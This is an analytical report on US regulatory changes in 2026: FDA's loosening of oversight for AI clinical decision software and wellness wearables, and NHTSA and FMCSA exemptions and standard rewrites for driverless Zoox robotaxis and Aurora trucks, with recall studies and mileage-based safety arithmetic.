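The risk is greater if an AI model extracts the diagnosis from written notes. Suppose the drug works only in tumours with a certain marker, and the model misreads "no evidence of the marker" as a positive result in one record out of 200. A clinic that uses it for 2,000 patients a year would get ten wrong recommendations. Oncologists would catch these by looking at the original report, but if they do so nine times out of ten, about one patient a year would be recommended the wrong drug without anyone noticing. A premarket reviewer could have asked for the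 error rate on real records, including badly written ones. Now the developer only has to give doctors enough information to judge its recommendations for themselves, and if the clinic finds the error, nobody has to report it to FDA.

The other example that FDA dropped is harder to classify. It was software that identified patients with possible opioid addiction from family history, prescription patterns and geographical data. It too had counted as a device only because of the third criterion, but FDA did not move it to the list of non-devices. Its maker would have to decide whether there is only one clinically appropriate answer, and whether accepted sources support using a patient's location to predict addiction. If the software were wrong, a doctor could refuse someone pain relief.

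### Wearables

FDA changed its policy on wellness products the same day. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) says that the agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules for devices. Those rules include premarket review, labelling, quality systems and malfunction reports.

The policy is old, but FDA widened it. FDA had previously held that a product measuring blood pressure is a medical device, because blood pressure is so closely tied to hypertension, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, about a blood pressure feature. Six months later it stepped back from that position, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. A band can now estimate blood pressure alongside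 sleep and pulse without being treated as a medical device. A wearable can also estimate blood glucose for people interested in nutrition, if it warns diabetics not to use it.

FDA's conditions are that the sensor must not pierce the skin, and the maker must not present the product as a substitute for a cleared device, call it medical grade, or use it to guide treatment. If the numbers look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, for example through its own tests, but it does not have to send FDA the results.

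These conditions make a wearable unlikely to hurt anyone directly. The more likely harm is false reassurance. A man with dangerously high blood pressure might see normal readings on his wrist for a year and not go to a doctor. If he then has a stroke, nobody will have a reason to report the band. But many people with high blood pressure never check it, and a reasonably accurate band could send some of them to a clinic. Whether the policy helps overall depends mostly on accuracy, which FDA has stopped checking for these products.

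FDA allows the band to suggest seeing a professional when readings are out of range, but the message must not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A company that wants to tell customers they may have hypertension still has to go through review, which gives companies a reason to keep their warnings vague.

On January 7 FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance described how a developer should show that a program's output is linked to the disease, that the program calculates that output correctly, and that the result is useful in the care of real patients. It was never binding, and FDA had adopted it from an international group of regulators. FDA still refers readers to that group's version in the decision support guidance it reissued three weeks later. The withdrawal therefore seems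 mostly a formality, provided that FDA's reviewers keep asking the same questions. But developers whose products don't go through review have lost an official American statement of what good evidence looks like.

### How much review was catching

If premarket review seldom finds problems, patients lose little when a product skips it. Studies of FDA-authorized AI devices give this view some support, but they can also be read as evidence against it.

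*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices authorized up to November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of them, about 6%. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

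A more demanding review might have found the faults that appear in the first year. But recalls only involve faults that review missed, so a recall study can't measure how many FDA caught by keeping products off the market or making companies fix them first. Recalls also depend on how carefully a company looks for problems. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may have pushed them to launch too early, but big companies also sell more units and have better systems for handling complaints.

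The public evidence behind the authorizations is patchy. For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues read the public summaries for 903 devices. Of these summaries, 56% included a clinical performance study and 24% stated that the maker had not done one. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results separately for men and women. FDA reviewers see more than the summaries contain, so they may have had better evidence than the public does. Still, for many devices they probably checked engineering and documentation more than whether patients benefit.

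Adverse event reports are no better as a guide. Babic and colleagues, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), studied the reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that FDA's system is not good enough to assess their safety. FDA's database was built for events such as a broken part or an injured patient, while an AI model more often fails by getting gradually worse on a group of patients it was not trained on. The 2021 proposal failed because of the same weakness, since a few dozen reports can't show that a device type is safe enough to exempt.

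These studies support dropping review only if something else can do its job, and the record of software that never went through review is not encouraging. The best-known case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals used the model without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Its accuracy was well below what Epic had reported.

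The researchers found this using existing records, without a trial. FDA asks for similar comparisons in 510(k) files, so a reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting the gap. The case also shows that a product FDA would treat as a device can spread widely if FDA doesn't enforce its rules. It is one model, and other unreviewed software may well work better.

The evidence and FDA's statement that it put every file under one product code on hold suggest that review catches a fair number of weak tests and a smaller but unknown number of bad products. Review also lets through products that fail soon afterwards. This is a better argument for improving review than for ending it, at least for software that reads images or warns of emergencies, where errors do the most harm.

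### Who checks instead

FDA defends the January guidances by arguing that clear limits help developers and let the agency concentrate on larger risks. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, compared some of these products to ChatGPT and Google, and said that FDA should promote them and guard against "major safety concerns", according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Reviewers' time is scarce after a year of staff losses, and reviewing low-risk products such as some risk calculators leaves less of it for stroke software.

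How much time the change saves depends on how many such products were going through review. If developers were submitting many, FDA has gained time and patients have lost a check. If most developers had ignored the 2022 guidance, both the gain and the loss are small. FDA has not published a count, so its argument is hard to assess.

Where FDA stops reviewing medical AI before sale, hospitals and doctors are left to check it, and their ability to do so varies greatly. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of the hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Richer hospitals did more of this testing. Harrison.ai says AI would help most in places like rural hospitals, but a rural hospital with no data scientists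 would be the least able to find out whether the software works there.

Local testing has an advantage because FDA can't know how a model will perform on each hospital's patients. But if 500 hospitals each have to discover the same flaw, they duplicate a lot of work, and they don't have to share what they find. Physicians also have more at stake than developers when software is wrong, since the decision to follow its advice is legally theirs. The fourth criterion strengthens that arrangement by requiring the software to show the basis for its advice. This works well when the basis is a published guideline and a few test results, but much less well for a large neural network, whose developer can describe the training data and the validation study but not why the model gave a particular patient a high score.

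Congress could fill part of the gap without restoring premarket review, for example by requiring makers of unreviewed clinical software to register it and report serious errors. That would cost them far less than a 510(k) and would give FDA the information it needs to judge whether it is exempting the right software from review.

### Europe's proposals

The European Union has been considering similar changes through legislation. Under its current device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products before sale. Developers complain that this is slow and expensive. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would loosen the classification rules for some software, so that more of it could fall into the lowest class, where makers certify their own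 products.

The Commission also proposed to change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Under the current Act, an AI device that needs assessment by a notified body also counts as high-risk AI and must meet the Act's requirements on training data, human oversight and record-keeping. Under the proposal, these requirements would no longer apply directly, and the Commission could add AI requirements through device law instead. Supporters say this would spare makers from proving similar things twice. If the Commission wrote equivalent requirements into device law, makers would save only paperwork, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that it will. This change is separate from the digital omnibus, which concerned when the high-risk requirements begin.

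The December proposal is a draft law, so the existing device rules still apply. Software that moved into the lowest class would no longer need an outside check, but it would still be a medical device, so its maker would have to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. In that respect the European plan is closer to the exemption that FDA refused Harrison.ai than to the guidance that FDA issued in January, under which those duties no longer apply either.

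## Exempting driverless vehicles from safety standards

An exemption leaves a rule in force but excuses particular vehicles from it. In July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, carry paying passengers in cars with no steering wheel or pedals. In October FMCSA excused Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, from a rule about warning triangles.

A regulator can attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from a rule, but not once it has repealed the rule. Zoox's exempted cars now operate under closer federal supervision than Waymo's, which have ordinary driving controls and did not need an exemption. The evidence that exempted vehicles are as safe as compliant ones is weaker, because part of Zoox's case is confidential and its fleet is far too small for its driving record to show this.

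### The legal grounds

The vehicle safety act forbids manufacturers to sell or deploy a vehicle that fails any standard that applies to it, but it lets NHTSA make temporary exceptions. NHTSA handles most commercial requests under Part 555 of its regulations. The manufacturer must establish one of these grounds:

1. Complying would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that build 10,000 vehicles a year or fewer can use this ground.
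2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that protects people at least as well as the standard does.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that meet the standards.

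NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety act. A hardship exemption can last up to three years. The others last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, though a company can apply for renewal. The agency can set any terms it considers appropriate.

The hardship and low-emission grounds for exemption do not require a vehicle to be as safe as one that meets the standards, so the law is looser than its defenders sometimes suggest. Zoox used the overall-safety ground, which lets a strength in one part of a vehicle make up for a weakness in another.

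NHTSA had already used Part 555 for a driverless vehicle in 2020, when it exempted Nuro's small, seatless delivery vehicle on the low-emission and overall-safety grounds. ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis* reports that General Motors applied for an exemption for passenger cars in 2018 and withdrew in 2020, then applied again in 2022 and withdrew in October 2024. Zoox applied in August 2025 and received a decision in just over 11 months.

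### How Zoox got a demonstration permit

Before it asked for an exemption, Zoox certified in 2022 that its car met all the federal standards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Like any carmaker in the United States, it did not need a federal official to agree.

NHTSA disagreed. It opened an investigation, inspected two of the cars, and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations of the standards, according to the NHTSA document that closed the case.

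The dispute was partly about what the standards require of a car without a human driver. In its June 2025 request for an exemption, Zoox (2025) maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a vehicle could lack a driver's seat and some manual controls. NHTSA held that certain hand and foot controls, and visibility aids such as wipers and mirrors, were still mandatory. Zoox thought the agency could have settled the question by reinterpreting its rules, but applied for an exemption "in order to resolve this matter". It expected to keep its existing cars on public roads while NHTSA decided.

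The permit that NHTSA granted on August 4, 2025 was a demonstration exemption, which differs from a Part 555 exemption in several ways.

| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, demonstrations and similar uses | Commercial sale or deployment |
| Safety finding required by statute | None | Depends on the ground; equal overall safety for Zoox |
| Public comment | Not required | Required |
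| Number of vehicles | Those named in NHTSA's letter | 2,500 a year, except on the hardship ground |
| Fares | Zoox could not keep any | Allowed |
| Zoox's dates | August 4, 2025 to August 4, 2026 | July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 |

NHTSA traditionally gave demonstration exemptions to imported vehicles, including 347 driverless ones between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 it made American-built driverless vehicles eligible too, and Zoox was the first company to receive an exemption under the change.

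The settlement may encourage other companies to certify their cars as compliant first and negotiate later, because Zoox put cars on the road that NHTSA's inspectors thought illegal and ended up with permission to run them. But NHTSA also made Zoox remove or cover every statement that the cars met the standards, and it gained control over how they operated. It would have achieved neither if Zoox's reading of the rules had prevailed.

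Under the conditions in the letter from NHTSA (2025), Zoox could run at most 50 vehicles at once until it had filed a full month's report and met with the agency. The vehicles had to stay within named areas, at no more than 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas. Zoox had to report crashes within one business day, and any car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes within five business days. Each month it also had to report hard braking, unplanned disengagements, lost connections lasting more than 15 seconds, and the miles driven by each car.

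NHTSA's critics want mileage data from the whole industry. The agency declined in 2026 to add mileage to its crash-reporting order, although it had already obtained this data from a fleet that needed an exemption.

### The eight standards

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on August 22, 2025. NHTSA (2026) granted it for portions of eight standards, and the rest of each standard still applies. The table lists the main parts of each standard that assume a human driver.

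| Standard | What it requires with a driver in mind |
|---|---|
| 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears the windshield so the driver can see |
| 104, wiping and washing | Wipers and washers for the same purpose |
| 108, lamps and reflectors | Driver-operated controls, such as a switch between headlamp beams |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors, and a screen showing the view behind |
| 135, brakes | A foot pedal for the main brakes |
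| 201, interior impact | Padded sun visors |
| 205, glazing | Glass that the driver can see clearly through |
| 208, crash protection | Air bag warning labels, normally on the sun visors |

The change NHTSA plans for all vehicles under standards 201 and 208 concerns only sun visors and warning labels. The last entry looks alarming because standard 208 also sets the requirements for air bags and crash tests. Waiving the visor label for a vehicle without visors does little harm, provided the warning appears somewhere else. Zoox submitted its own air bag label with its application.

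The visibility standards matter more, because someone or something still has to see the road. Cameras and other sensors replace the mirrors, and whatever keeps those sensors clear replaces the wipers. No federal standard tests the sensors or the systems that keep them clear. The maker of a compliant car must show that its wipers clear a set area of glass, but there is no equivalent test for a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light.

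### What commenters wanted

Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* opened the application to comment for 30 days in March 2026 and drew 120 comments. The American Council of the Blind (2026) supported Zoox, whose cars would carry people who cannot drive. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also supported Zoox. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that the law doesn't require strict compliance when another design is at least as safe.

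The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, made the fullest case for approval. The standards include steering wheels, pedals and mirrors because their writers assumed a person would drive, so the institute thinks NHTSA should judge driverless vehicles by outcomes. It adds that the exemption process keeps the burden of proof on the company and gives NHTSA real-world data for writing better standards. The argument is persuasive for the brake pedal, but the claim that applying such standards to a driverless car "does nothing to enhance safety" is less persuasive, because the visibility rules serve a purpose that the software now has to fulfil.

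The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to refuse Zoox's exemption request. It worried about how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure, hacking, and how little Zoox had said about the conditions in which its car could drive safely. Its stronger argument was a legal one based on NHTSA's own guidance, which warns companies that an exemption is not a way around standards that merely conflict with their preferred design, and that a company with a radically different vehicle may do better to petition for a new rule. The unions said that granting the request would make Zoox's terms the industry's de facto standard.

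The guidance is still relevant even though the unions' members may lose work to driverless vehicles. The agency granted the exemption and is also rewriting the standards, which it says may make exemptions like this unnecessary.

The unions also listed conditions for NHTSA to impose if it approved the application, and NHTSA adopted conditions similar to several of them. Zoox cannot sell the cars to the public, and it must report much more than crashes.

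### The terms of the grant

NHTSA's *Operational Authorizations* set out what Zoox may do, and the agency can widen or narrow them as the technology develops. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the main conditions. According to Carrier Management and GDN Online, remote operators must also be in the United States, and Zoox must publish maps of where it operates.

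Waymo's fleet makes a useful comparison, because its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals.

| | Zoox under the exemption | Robotaxi that meets every standard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal decision before deployment | NHTSA reviews an application and takes comments | None; the maker certifies |
| Remote staff | Trained assistants available at all times | No federal requirement |
| Bad weather | No operation | Company and state regulators decide |
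| Monthly federal reports | Disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations | Minor crashes above a threshold |
| Software | Company discloses milestone releases | No routine disclosure |
| Stopping the fleet | NHTSA can order every car to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk | Usually a recall |

The exemption formally added oversight, because NHTSA could order the whole Zoox fleet off the road in an afternoon. If the fleet complied with the safety standards, the agency would normally have to investigate a defect first, unless the company stopped operating it voluntarily.

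NHTSA can also loosen these conditions more easily than it could amend a regulation. It took public comment on the application, but it reserved the power to change the operating terms by letter and publish the letter afterwards. Someone who supported the exemption because of a weather limit may not learn that the limit was removed until the letter is published.

A weather limit also works only if the car or its remote staff recognise when it applies. The 2025 permit barred driving in heavy smoke, and Transport Topics reports that Zoox recently recalled its software because of how the cars navigate heavy smoke. The recall is a sign that the safety system worked, but it also shows that a written limit is not enough on its own.

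The most important limitation is that the extra oversight applies only while a car needs the exemption. After that, NHTSA cannot use the exemption to demand monthly reports or US-based remote staff. State permit requirements remain, and Zoox still needs those permits before it can charge fares everywhere it wants to (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

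### What "equal overall safety" rests on

Zoox supported its application with nine appendices and later answered questions from NHTSA about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. It claimed confidentiality for parts of this material, so the public docket contains redacted copies. The public can read the owner's manual, the emergency response guide and the sheet that shows firefighters how to cut the car open, but it cannot check the full technical case.

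The earlier permit was no more transparent. NHTSA withheld the attachments to Zoox's 2025 request in full and blacked out one of the permit's 28 conditions entirely. The unions complained of too little detail about where and when the cars can drive safely, but they could not know whether Zoox had failed to provide that detail or had given it only to NHTSA.

Companies can reasonably keep some design details secret from competitors, but the public comment period is supposed to let outside engineers find mistakes. Reporters found mistakes of this kind in the government's figures on oil-train brakes.

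NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately". NHTSA can measure braking distance on a test track, whether or not the vehicle has a brake pedal, and compare it with the standard, but it has no standard for how well a robotaxi detects a child between parked cars.

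NHTSA's finding is therefore better supported for the vehicle itself than for the software that drives it. NHTSA can fairly reply that this is true of every robotaxi. A Waymo car meets the standards without any federal test of its driving, so a Zoox car that matches it in other respects may be as safe as a compliant robotaxi, even if nobody knows how either compares with a careful human driver. This satisfies the statute, which compares exempt vehicles with nonexempt ones, but "equal overall safety" in this sense does not mean that the car drives as well as a person.

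### How many miles would prove it

Road experience could eventually answer the question. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. For human drivers, they used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

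If deaths happen independently at a steady rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is *e* raised to the power −*rm*, which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. At the human average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives this far with no deaths has, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than the human average.

The table estimates how far Zoox could drive under its two-year exemption. One row uses the 105 vehicles that the company had at the time of the grant, according to Tolomia. The other rows assume that it builds all 5,000 cars the cap allows, either at a steady pace or with each year's 2,500 ready on the first day. A robotaxi is in use for much of the day, so 50,000 miles a year, or 137 a day, is a reasonable central guess. The estimates also assume that no car is off the road for long.

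| Fleet over two years | 30,000 miles per car a year | 50,000 miles | 70,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 105 cars | 6 million | 11 million | 15 million |
| Grows steadily to 5,000 | 150 million | 250 million | 350 million |
| Each year's 2,500 ready on day one | 225 million | 375 million | 525 million |

Zoox would need thousands of cars to drive 275 million miles in two years. If it built all 5,000 at a steady pace, each would have to average about 55,000 miles a year, or about 37,000 if each year's 2,500 were ready on the first day of that year. Its present fleet would cover about 4% of the distance. Even if those cars were five times as deadly as human drivers, they would have a better than even chance of getting through the two years without a death.

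Several assumptions make the real test harder:

- A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times safer would manage it about 74% of the time.
- One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million, whoever was at fault.
- The national average includes country roads and drunk drivers. If the fair comparison for city streets were 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 500 million miles.
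- The calculation treats two years of driving as a test of one system, although Zoox will keep changing the software.

NHTSA therefore could not have waited for Zoox's own death rate to prove its vehicles safe, and it probably won't have that proof when the exemption expires in 2028. The missing proof alone was no reason to refuse the exemption, since a new model from an ordinary manufacturer has no such record either. But the exemption should not become permanent just because nobody has died.

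### Crash rates from driverless fleets

Injuries and air bag deployments are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure differences in their rates sooner. Waymo has by far the best data. In a 2025 paper led by Kristofer Kusano, Waymo researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse 85% less often, with a range of 39% to 99%, and crashes that injured pedestrians 92% less often.

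An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which do not depend on a police officer's report. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than expected for human drivers.

Waymo staff worked on both studies, and the company chooses where and when its cars drive. But the gap between its cars and human drivers is too large for ordinary differences in reporting to explain, and the two studies used different kinds of records. Waymo's cars were very probably safer than the human drivers around them on the city streets they served. That result doesn't necessarily apply to freeways, as Waymo's construction-zone recall showed.

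Waymo's record also doesn't cover Zoox, which has its own sensors and software and a differently shaped car. A regulator who relied on that record to exempt a rival would be treating one product's success as evidence for another, which the FDA refused to do for Harrison.ai. Waymo's record does show that a large reduction in injuries is possible, so delay also risks avoidable injuries.

Zoox could produce comparable evidence fairly soon. If human drivers in the same areas were in about 1.5 air bag crashes per million miles, an equally safe fleet would be expected to have about 15 in 10 million miles. Three or four would be a strong result, and 25 would be a warning. NHTSA can collect crash and mileage data from Zoox, and publishing the data would let outsiders judge the exemption by its results.

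### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

Trucks provide a second test of equal safety, and in this case the regulator changed its mind. When a commercial truck stops on a highway, FMCSA requires the driver to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. On a divided highway, the devices go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a hill or bend hides the truck, the driver must put one between 100 and 500 feet away.

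In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, asked to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The law allows FMCSA to grant exemptions of up to five years if they are likely to achieve at least the same level of safety. It also allows waivers of up to three months, which need no public comment. Neither has a vehicle cap like the one in Part 555.

FMCSA refused in December 2024. It found too little evidence that the beacons would be as safe, and it considered the request too broad because it would also have covered other companies' driverless trucks. Aurora challenged the refusal in court. The agency granted a waiver in January 2026 and a five-year exemption that October.

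The legal test was the same throughout, so FMCSA had to reach the opposite conclusion about safety. Between the two decisions, the administration changed and Aurora began its first commercial runs without a driver, in Texas in 2025. Those runs could show that the beacons worked mechanically, but not much about crashes. If Aurora's trucks had made 500 roadside stops without being hit, the true risk could still be as high as one collision in every 167 stops, by the same arithmetic as for deaths, and that would be intolerable on a busy highway.

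Useful new evidence would have to come from experiments that measure how far away approaching drivers notice a stopped truck and how soon they slow down or change lanes. The beacons have the advantage that they start flashing at once, while a driver has ten minutes to put out triangles, and that nobody has to walk along the shoulder in the dark.

Cab-mounted lights are weakest when a truck has stopped just beyond a hill or bend. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second, so a triangle 500 feet before the truck gives an approaching driver about five seconds' warning. A light on the cab gives no warning until the cab comes into view, though its glow may help at night. To be convincing, the case for the exemption would need tests of this situation or a requirement that Aurora's trucks avoid stopping there whenever they can. Without either, FMCSA would have replaced a protective rule with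 one that works better on straight roads but worse where a stopped truck is hardest to see.

### Raising the cap to 90,000

Bills in Congress in 2026 proposed raising the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year per manufacturer. The main one is the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee considered in February. In 2017 the House passed a bill of the same name that would have raised the limit to 25,000 and then in steps to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass it.

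The 2026 proposal has not become law. After the Zoox grant, Baker Donelson wrote that efforts in Congress to build a federal framework around equivalent safety appeared to have stalled. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate controlled by Democrats.

Supporters argue that nobody can build a car factory economically for 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors' experience supports them. In 2024 it shelved its purpose-built robotaxi, the Origin, citing cost and regulatory uncertainty over the design. A small cap may also favour whichever company gets an exemption first, and Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) described the Zoox decision this way.

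A larger fleet would also produce evidence faster. If a manufacturer built 90,000 cars a year at a steady pace and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would reach 275 million miles in about four months.

But it would already have more than 30,000 cars on the road by then. After two years the fleet would have driven about 9 billion miles. At the RAND average for human drivers, that distance would result in about 98 deaths. A fleet twice as deadly would have 196, and one half as deadly would have 49. Under the present cap, the figures would be about three deaths for human drivers, five or six for the worse fleet, and one or two for the better one. The cap reduces the harm from a wrong decision and the benefit of a right one by the same proportion.

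Opponents also fear that mass exemptions would replace rulemaking. The unions' objection to "governing by exemption" is stronger at 90,000 vehicles than at 2,500, because at that scale the terms of an exemption would be the main safety law for much of the industry. NHTSA, whose staff shrank in 2025, would have to read the monthly reports, inspect the fleets and decide when to stop them.

Instead of choosing between limits of 2,500 and 90,000 vehicles, Congress could let a company earn a higher limit by publishing its mileage and injury crashes and showing that it does at least as well as human drivers in the same places. NHTSA has already used a small version of this approach, requiring Zoox to start with 50 cars and file a month of reports before it could run more. The 2017 bill raised the cap over time, but raising it as evidence accumulates would give companies a reason to collect the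 data and the public a reason to trust it.

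## Rewriting vehicle standards written for human drivers

An exemption excuses one company's cars from a standard for a few years at most. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. Those changes cover every manufacturer, have no end date and put no limit on how many cars a company may build. In June 2026 the agency issued 14 final rules that deleted text from its standards. By the end of July it had proposed changing five standards for cars that nobody inside can drive.

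Most of these changes would remove little protection directly. The bigger loss would be that NHTSA could no longer impose exemption conditions on a car like Zoox's, because the car would meet the rewritten standards without an exemption. NHTSA has no standard for how well a car drives itself that could replace those conditions.

### Three of the June deletions

Deleting the old roof-strength standard did not reduce protection, because a newer standard already covered every new car. The only comment came from the Chinese government, which wanted a two-year transition for vehicles built to the old standard. NHTSA answered that the new one had been fully binding since model year 2016. Owners of older cars lost no protection either, because federal law still forbids dealers and repair shops to disable safety features that were required when a car was built.

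The steering-column change created an exemption from a limit that was in force. In a 30 mph crash into a barrier, the top of the column may move back no more than five inches. Carmakers no longer have to meet that limit if they certify a vehicle to the air bag tests in standard 208, which measure the effects on a dummy but not how far the column moves.

NHTSA had already rejected the same change twice, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2025). When it proposed the change in 1995, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that short drivers sit close to the air bag, so a column moving towards them could injure them. NHTSA dropped the proposal in 1998 because carmakers were then allowed to test air bags on a sled, which jolts the dummies without crushing the car and so cannot show whether the column moves. In 2006 it refused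 a petition from Honda because the crash test with unbelted dummies was slower than the steering-column test, and Honda had offered no data to show that standard 208 would detect a column that moved too far.

Most of those objections now have an answer. Carmakers can no longer use the sled, and standard 208 includes tests with a small female dummy in a seat pushed fully forward. Researchers at George Mason University simulated crashes in which the column came close to the five-inch limit, and concluded that a car that exceeded it would also fail standard 208, because the crash would compress the dummy's chest too far.

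The answer on speed is less complete. Standard 208 still tests unbelted dummies at no more than 25 mph, and a crash at that speed has 31% less energy than one at 30 mph, the speed of the steering-column test. NHTSA relies on the test with belted dummies, which runs at 35 mph and which it says has 26.5% more crash energy than the steering-column test. The correct figure is 36%, because energy rises with the square of speed. NHTSA seems to have done the division the wrong way round, since the 30 mph crash has 26.5% less energy than the 35 mph one. The error understates NHTSA's own case, so it does no harm here, but it got through a public comment period.

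Carmakers probably have to provide as much protection as before, though the evidence for this relies heavily on one simulation study. NHTSA could check by measuring the steering column in the barrier crash tests it already runs and publishing the results. The 1995 proposal received six comments, two opposed. The 2025 version received one, from the carmakers' trade group. Safety groups may have found the new evidence convincing, or they may have been too busy to comment, since NHTSA published 15 proposals that day.

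Obsolete text also has to be deleted carefully, because other standards may refer to it. The carmakers' group suggested removing a paragraph in the side-impact standard about a crash dummy that NHTSA no longer uses in those tests. The agency kept it because the standard on head injuries inside the car still refers to it, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 214; Side Impact Protection* (2026). The side-impact standard also defined a "raised roof" by reference to the roof standard that NHTSA was deleting the same day, so the agency had to write the definition out in full. The agency still missed a faulty instruction in another of the 14 rules, which it fixed in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 210; Seat Belt Assembly Anchorages; Correction* (2026).

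### The call for "vestigial" standards

In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public to name safety requirements that had outlived their purpose, and compared them to the appendix and wisdom teeth. NHTSA was most interested in rules that:

1. require specific hardware that better technology has replaced;
2. use test procedures that do not suit new designs, such as cars without manual controls;
3. impose burdens without "a measurable increase in real-world safety";
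4. keep out new safety technology by favouring an older kind.

NHTSA's request was better than OSTP's. It asked each commenter to cite the rule and supply data or technical analysis showing that it had become useless, and it limited the exercise to rules it could change without compromising safety. However, it did not ask where the standards are too weak, and the third test is risky. If "measurable" means statistically detectable, many good rules would fail, because a rule that prevents a rare kind of crash may save lives every year without visibly changing the national figures.

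The agency received nearly forty comments. According to Covington, commenters named manual controls that hinder driverless cars, and brake and lighting requirements that newer technology has made pointless.

NHTSA probably already knew about most of the manual controls. It first asked the public about barriers to automated driving in 2018, and its researchers have since reviewed the standards one by one. The first two volumes of their research cover 30 standards, including those on shift displays, windshields and tire placards. The agency published its first proposals on March 16, 2026, eight days before the "vestigial" comment period closed. As with the OSTP request, officials had settled on some of the changes before calling for nominations.

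### What the proposals would drop and keep

NHTSA dealt with crash protection first, amending 13 standards in 2022 to suit vehicles with automated driving systems, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2026 proposals mainly concern what a driver sees and handles. They apply only to vehicles without manually operated driving controls, so a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet every standard in full.

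| Standard | Dropped for cars without manual controls | What stays | Class of what is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | Display of the selected gear | The rest of the standard | Paperwork |
| 103 and 104, windshield | Both standards: defrosting, defogging, wiping and washing | Only the general duty to build a car without safety defects | Protective rule |
| 110, tire placard | Placing it on the "driver's side" | The placard, on the left or in another place NHTSA approves | Paperwork |
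| 135, brakes | Foot control for the main brakes, hand or foot control for the parking brake | Stopping distances and other performance requirements | Paperwork, if NHTSA can still run the tests |

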